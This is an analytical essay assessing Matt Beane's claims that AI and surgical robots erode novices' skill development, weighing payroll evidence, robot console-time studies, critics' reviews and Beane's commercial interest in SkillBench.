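### Whether novices still get the work

None of this helps novices who aren't hired, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the support-agent study, has since found signs that employers are hiring fewer novices. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do.

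Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. That leaves young people's employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not lay more of them off. The fall was steepest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as a helper, as the support agents did, employment held steady or rose.

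The most serious challenge to this finding is that a bad job market for graduates would look much the same, because the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be jobs for graduates. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls 18 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

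They answer that AI may have its effect through education, because AI is best at replacing the kind of knowledge that schools teach. That may be right, but it would be hard to disprove. Their better answer is that the gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

It is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and say they have not shown that AI is the cause. Beane would predict this pattern, but its size across the economy is very uncertain.

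Payroll records can't show whether the young people who do get hired still work alongside experts. In Korte's *The cost of moving fast* (2026), an interview published by the software company Freshworks, Beane says a senior developer can now do two weeks of work in two hours and doesn't need to call on a junior. He adds that an internal report at Anthropic found that "people aren't going to each other anymore". This is Beane's summary of one company's report, and it is probably too sweeping. A junior who asks the AI instead may get a good answer, but the senior never hears the question and so has one less chance to see what the junior can do.

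### Beane's new definition

Beane does not mention the support-agent study in his interview with Korte or in an earlier one with the podcast Awesome at Your Job. In the earlier interview, he accepts that people can build "ridiculously more skill" by using AI fully, because they skip the repetitive parts and spend their time on the complex ones. He worries that an expert who benefits this way may leave a novice with nothing to do. But the support agents who gained most were novices using the AI themselves, so they match the people he says can build skill rather than the novices he worries about.

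Beane also tells the podcast that the default settings are part of the problem. His Substack post "Don't Let AI Dumb You Down" includes instructions that make ChatGPT offer a harder version of a task or suggest a person to talk to. He admits that he declines these offers at least 90% of the time. If Beane, who wrote *The Skill Code*, declines them that often, most people will probably switch them off.

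In the podcast, Beane treats productivity and skill as separate things that a company must trade off, and says that giving up some skill for a very large gain in output can be the right decision. By July 2026 he no longer saw them as distinct, and told Korte that skill development is just "the change in your productivity over time".

This makes the argument more persuasive to a finance chief, but it concedes a lot. By the new definition, the support agents with AI developed skill four or five times as fast as those without, since they made the same progress in two months instead of eight to ten. A worker would also count as gaining skill when the software improved and the worker learned nothing.

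Beane probably means something narrower. He tells Korte that good engineers want to get better at "taste, discretion, problem selection, architecture", which he thinks AI can't originate. The definition would work if it counted only changes in what people can do with the same tools, or with none. Those changes are difficult to measure, and Beane has a commercial interest in measuring them, because he founded SkillBench, which offers to tell employers whether their use of AI is building or eroding ability.

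### A 1.4-fold gain against a fixed ceiling

Beane asks Korte to imagine a bet in which a firm's productivity rises 1.4-fold now, but its upper limit then stays the same or slowly falls. He expects people to refuse the bet, but says many organisations are in effect accepting it.

Suppose the firm that takes the bet raises its output from 100 to 140 units a year and stays there. A second firm starts at 100 and improves by an illustrative 5% a year because its people keep learning. After seven years the second firm's annual output reaches 141, passing the first firm's, but it has produced only 814 units in total against the first firm's 980. Its total catches up only after about 14 years.

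That is a long time for a company to wait, and companies also value money now above money later. If future output is discounted by 5% a year, the learning firm needs about 16 years to catch up, and at 10% it needs 19.

Staff turnover makes waiting even less attractive. If people who leave take half of each year's improvement with them, the firm grows by only 2.5% a year. It then reaches 140 after 14 years and catches up in total after about 27, even without discounting. The problem is far worse in customer support, where 60% of agents leave each year, according to an industry estimate cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. If all agents were equally likely to leave, about one in 600 would still be there after seven years.

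So a firm that takes the bet may be acting quite sensibly in its own interest, at the expense of novices and later employers.

Beane's example also depends heavily on the ceiling being fixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note that AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. A firm whose staff learn nothing can still improve if its tools do. But the support agents' tool had learned from the best agents' conversations, and the study found that those agents also came to follow its suggestions more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from, and something like Beane's ceiling could appear.

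Beane's remedy is to cut the bonuses of managers who don't bring experts and juniors together on real work, even when that slows the work down. He compares this to a teaching hospital, which accepts slower operations so that residents can learn. The threat of a smaller bonus would give managers a reason to train juniors, but the firm would still be paying for skills that many of them will take to another employer.

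## Criticisms of Beane's field evidence and his replies

Critics who discuss Beane by name mostly question his remedies. The weaknesses of his surgical research are clearer from his own descriptions of it, and a few would apply to any ethnography. Beane does not answer a named critic in his interviews with Derek Korte or the podcast host Kaihan Krippendorff, but some of his remarks there and elsewhere are relevant to the objections.

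### One robot, mostly in urology

Beane studied only the da Vinci, mostly in urology and at leading hospitals. He explained in the 2015 Robohub article that he wanted "to uncover best practice".

This was a sensible choice for finding out whether training fails even under good conditions. If he had gone to hospitals that had just bought their first robot, critics could have blamed the residents' troubles on inexperience with it. But it's a poor basis for estimating how much practice the average resident gets, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Lesser hospitals may have fewer robots, but the residents Beane studied found that less expert surgeons handed over the controls more readily.

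Urology may also be an unusually hard specialty in which to start learning robotic surgery. Beane described his findings to doctors in *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows* (2018), and anonymous trainees discussed a version of the article in a Student Doctor Network thread, *Article on the pitfalls of robotic surgical training*. One urology trainee agreed with much of it but said urology has very few simple robotic operations for beginners. General surgeons can start residents on gallbladder and small hernia operations, and two general surgery trainees reported plenty of time on the robot.

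The same urology trainee defended the time spent assisting. The trainee wrote that helping at the bedside in more than 100 robotic prostate removals had taught them the anatomy "cold", whereas a junior assistant at an open operation can barely see into the pelvis. This anonymous post is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that robotic surgery teaches anatomy better than open surgery while giving residents less practice at operating.

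### Trusting the observer

Readers of any ethnography can't rerun the events, so they depend on the observer to notice what matters and choose fair examples. People may also behave differently while a researcher watches, but surgeons trying to make a good impression would presumably have taught more than usual, which would strengthen Beane's finding.

Beane may also have found what he expected to find. He told Krippendorff that he first saw the robot in 2012, in an empty operating room. Within a week, before he had watched an operation, he had drafted a research proposal that assumed training must be "really different". The blinded interviews were his main safeguard, but they couldn't remove the ideas he had formed during two years of observation.

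Beane has not always described his data in the same way. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, first printed in *Harvard Business Review* in 2019, he writes of "two years of watching surgeons and surgical residents" at 18 hospitals, but he had watched them at only five. Becker's Hospital Review's *Robot-assisted surgery leaves new surgeons without crucial skills, study finds* correctly separates the two-year comparison from the interviews at 13 hospitals.

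According to an article from UC Santa Barbara, Beane spent "thousands of hours" studying robotic surgery. This may be true, since two years of full-time work is about 4,000 hours, but readers could easily take it to mean time in the operating room, where he reports spending 478 hours.

### Competence and cause

The senior surgeons who told Beane which residents were good also decide who gets to operate. A resident who impresses them early gets more practice and more chances to impress them again. It's therefore hard to tell how far the successful residents became good through shadow learning, and how far they got the practice because they were already good.

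Residents' own accounts can also be inaccurate. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024), in *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, asked residents at a community hospital programme in Cincinnati how much of each operation they had done. The median was 26–50% by the residents' estimates and 51–75% by the robot's records. Among senior residents alone, who did most of the operations, the estimates and records did not differ significantly. At five hospitals Beane saw for himself how little residents operated, but at the other 13 he relied on what people told him.

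The comparison with open surgery takes the shorter working week into account, but it can't rule out differences between the operations, patients or surgeons, and it doesn't isolate the effect of robotic surgery needing fewer hands. Beane also reports that hospitals added robotic surgery to the curriculum without giving residents enough time to learn both methods thoroughly. He calls this "methodological overload", and it would leave residents short of practice even if every surgeon were eager to share the controls.

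Trainees were also losing independence in surgery more generally. *Trends in Urology Resident Surgical Autonomy* (2025) found a small but steady fall in autonomy between 2010 and 2021 in the case logs of chief (final-year) residents. *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, a national analysis of stomach and weight-loss surgery, found that fewer than half of chief residents' evaluations showed both meaningful autonomy and competence. About a third of the variation in autonomy was associated with the residency programme. Trainees in the Japanese survey *Gap analysis between trainees' subjective competencies and the competencies expected by instructors* reported little autonomy in several open operations as well as in robotic prostate, kidney and bladder operations.

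Beane conceded part of this in 2015, when he wrote that the robot "adds fuel to a fire that was already burning". The wider decline makes it risky to blame the robot for everything today's residents can't do, but it doesn't refute his argument.

### What the robots' records show

Other specialists have described the mechanism Beane proposed. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) notes that the robot makes surgeons less dependent on assistance and separates them from their trainees. Since then, researchers have used the da Vinci robot's records to measure how much trainees operate.

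At Ohio State University, Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, analysed lung operations, and Wang, Woelfel and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the pattern*, analysed gallbladder and hernia operations. Their results, with those from Cincinnati, vary a great deal:

| | Operations | Junior trainees' share | Senior trainees' share |
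|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 59 lung operations, 2022–23 | 2% | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | 420 gallbladder and hernia operations, 2019–21 | 27% | 42% |
| Yoder and colleagues | 66 mixed operations, 2022 | 0–25% (median) | 51–75% (median) |

The first two rows are averages, and all three measure time at the controls slightly differently. For comparison, Kristen's 15 minutes in a four-hour operation would be about 6%.

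The lung results are closest to Beane's. Senior trainees did at least half the work, measured by time using the instruments, in only six of 42 operations. They did 42% of the easiest step, cutting a ligament below the lung, but only 14% of the dissection around the pulmonary artery, where a slip is most dangerous. The average might have been higher without four senior trainees from another specialty, whom surgeons probably trusted with less. The researchers also left out the simplest lung operations. Some of the researchers work for Intuitive, the robot's maker, and the paper promotes the company's software for tracking trainees. However, a low figure for trainees does not reflect well on the robot.

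In the two general-surgery studies, residents do much more than Beane's account suggests, but both studies probably overstate how much residents do. Wang and colleagues counted only operations in which a resident took the controls, and Yoder and colleagues relied on residents to submit reports, nearly all of which came from seniors. None of the three studies compares robotic with open surgery, so none can confirm or refute the ten- to twenty-fold drop Beane reports.

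Evidence from urology is more limited. In an international survey, *Current training landscape for novice robotic surgeons*, respondents most often said that novices had access to about 20–30% of their hospital's robotic cancer operations and 10–20% of the others. Only four respondents, or 5%, reported full access. This supports Beane, although access to an operation doesn't show how much of it a novice performs.

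Surgeons can hand over control to trainees quickly in the right setting. *Robotic performance metrics model fellow proficiency* followed five transplant fellows, who had already finished residency, through 101 operations to remove a donor's kidney. The researchers estimated that a fellow would control the robot for at least 80% of the active time by the 14th case and at least 99% by the 32nd. Both figures partly depend on how much the supervising surgeon trusted the fellow, so they measure skill imperfectly.

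### Why some surgeons share the controls

Wang and colleagues also interviewed six of the nine surgeons in their study. One books an extra hour and a half to two hours for every robotic operation so that residents can learn, and so does perhaps three a day instead of four. Another described a division that schedules six a day and gives them to fellows, because residents would be too slow and anyone who does fewer than six takes a pay cut. Surgeons with less than ten years' experience gave senior residents 57% of the console time, compared with 34% from more experienced surgeons.

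These interviews are good support for Beane's view that leaving novices out is a choice, and they show how much that choice depends on pay and scheduling. The surgeons also said the second console makes teaching easier. Beane saw no notable benefit from it at his sites, but both observations make sense if the console helps only surgeons who already want to hand over control.

Letting trainees do more of an operation may have smaller drawbacks than surgeons fear. Guo and colleagues found no significant link between the trainee's share of a lung operation and its length or cost, though patients bled slightly more when trainees did more. But the study was small, and surgeons presumably gave trainees the easier parts, so it can't show that the same would hold for the harder parts.

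### Whether the finding is out of date

In his thesis, Beane argues that rule-bending is probably most important in the first ten to twenty years after a technology substantially changes surgical work. The da Vinci went on sale in 2000, so urology should be leaving that period now, which is a reason to expect improvement. The general-surgery figures appear consistent with this but don't confirm it, because they come from easier operations and different hospitals.

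Surveys of readiness are mixed. *Fellow perceptions of robotic surgery preparedness for fellowship* surveyed 78 surgeons in advanced training after residency. Of these, 31% strongly agreed that they had started that training with enough robotic skill to operate autonomously, and 24% strongly disagreed. The 31% is higher than Beane's estimate that at most one in five residents at top institutions were succeeding, but the fellows were rating themselves, and their ratings may not match their actual skill.

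In some places the problem is simply a lack of robots. Costello (2023), in *Junior surgeons must be trained for robotics revolution*, explains that Australian surgeons train in public hospitals, many of which have no robot, so they may finish seven years of training without seeing one. Costello cites Beane but describes shadow learning as watching a surgeon who is still too unsure of the robot to hand over the controls. Beane uses the term for the ways some residents avoid only watching.

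Beane has made stronger claims about the consequences over time. He told Korte that robotic surgery has left "fewer surgeons out there fit for duty" and that the public is suffering as a result. He gave no figures, and the studies of console time don't test either claim. His earlier work suggests one reason harm to patients might be hard to detect. A chapter of his thesis compares well-maintained robots with an unreliable one and finds that patients did just as well with the unreliable one because the staff worked harder to make up for its faults.

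### Four studies from other workplaces

Beane needed evidence from other occupations to show that the problem extends beyond surgery, so for *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* he drew on field studies by four other researchers. He told Krippendorff that he had started with about a dozen settings and that, at an abstract level, "exactly the same thing" was happening. In his retelling, only one of the four studies is clearly about novices losing contact with experts.

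Callen Anthony studied an investment bank where junior analysts only pulled reports. Beane adds that one group ignored this arrangement and had the juniors work alongside the senior partners. This was slower and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole valuation process. The group also discovered that software packages it had treated as interchangeable could produce valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

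Benjamin Shestakofsky studied a start-up that matched labourers with jobs. Its algorithm made poor matches, so managers in San Francisco hired people in the Philippines to do the matching by hand, and others in Las Vegas to help labourers who had trouble with the platform. The managers and engineers then heard less from their customers and lost a chance to learn. But they were in charge, and they outsourced the work because the machine did too little, whereas Beane's theory is about machines that do so much that experts no longer need help.

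Beane recognises that this example is odd. He told Krippendorff that the managers were "the novice in that setting" and the customers were their mentors. If managers can count as novices and customers as experts, almost any loss of contact at work would fit the theory.

Shreeharsh Kelkar studied professors who had to learn edX, a platform for online courses, while keeping up their ordinary teaching. They had too much to learn at once, but Beane does not describe the platform cutting them off from any expert.

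Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers whose software sent them to the 500-foot squares of the city where it predicted crime. Their chiefs assumed they would learn to use the predictions on the beat, and avoided telling them what to do when they arrived. Many officers never understood the system and dismissed it. They needed better instruction, but the software did not allow senior officers to do the job without them.

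The article is more careful than the interview, because it lists four obstacles to learning and uses each study to illustrate one. Together the studies suggest that new technology can disrupt learning in several ways. Only the banking study supports the narrower claim, that experts stop needing novices, in a second occupation. Beane now says he has "generalized this to over 30 contexts", but in the interview he doesn't list them or explain what would count as an exception. His original dozen contexts included bomb disposal, which he elsewhere presents as a success.

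### Reviews of *The Skill Code*

Steven Hunt, a psychologist who helps companies use personnel technology, reviewed *The Skill Code* for SIOP, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. He recommends the book and thinks it does "an excellent job" of explaining how technology widens the gap between experts and novices. But he thinks it lacks remedies that companies could apply on a large scale.

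As an example, Hunt cites Beane's unanswered question about how an employer could measure and reward recovery from minor mistakes. Hunt replies that psychologists have studied this extensively and have tested methods for it. His criticism seems fair, even though he refers readers to two of his own books and most of the remedies he wants are products of the kind his profession sells.

Beane does not mention the review in his interview with Korte. In the book, he concedes that there is "probably no answer" that works equally well everywhere. He has also worked on at least one remedy that could spread widely. *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (IEEE Spectrum, 2022) describes his early-stage project with Juho Kim to build a shared library of surgical videos that trainees and surgeons could annotate, modelled on how programmers share code on GitHub.

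Hunt also complains that Beane says nothing about retraining experts whose skills become obsolete. This is a little too strong, because the book's inverted apprenticeships are about senior people learning new tools. But those people kept their positions, so their examples offer little help to the experts Hunt is asking about.

In a blog review, dphummel argues that Beane doesn't explain why organisations put short-term output ahead of skill, and that he should try to prevent damage rather than repair it. Beane answers the first point in a passage of the book that Hunt quotes. He compares lost skill to pollution, because firms enjoy the higher output and "don't feel the pain of robbing the next generation". He therefore sees a role for government.

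### Beane's commercial interest

Beane now uses SkillBench to sell a response to the problem he describes. He told Korte that companies currently "have no way to know" whether they are getting AI right, which is also an argument for buying his product.

This interest can hardly have shaped the surgical fieldwork, much of which he had done by 2015. It matters more for his recent claims about a skills crisis in business. He says he talks with the leaders of four to six organisations a week. Leaders who seek him out are probably more worried than most, so their worries, which may be justified, are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

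Beane acknowledged to Korte that layoffs made in the name of AI might even raise productivity in the long run, and that there is "not nearly enough research". He then gave robotic surgery as his example of what can go wrong.
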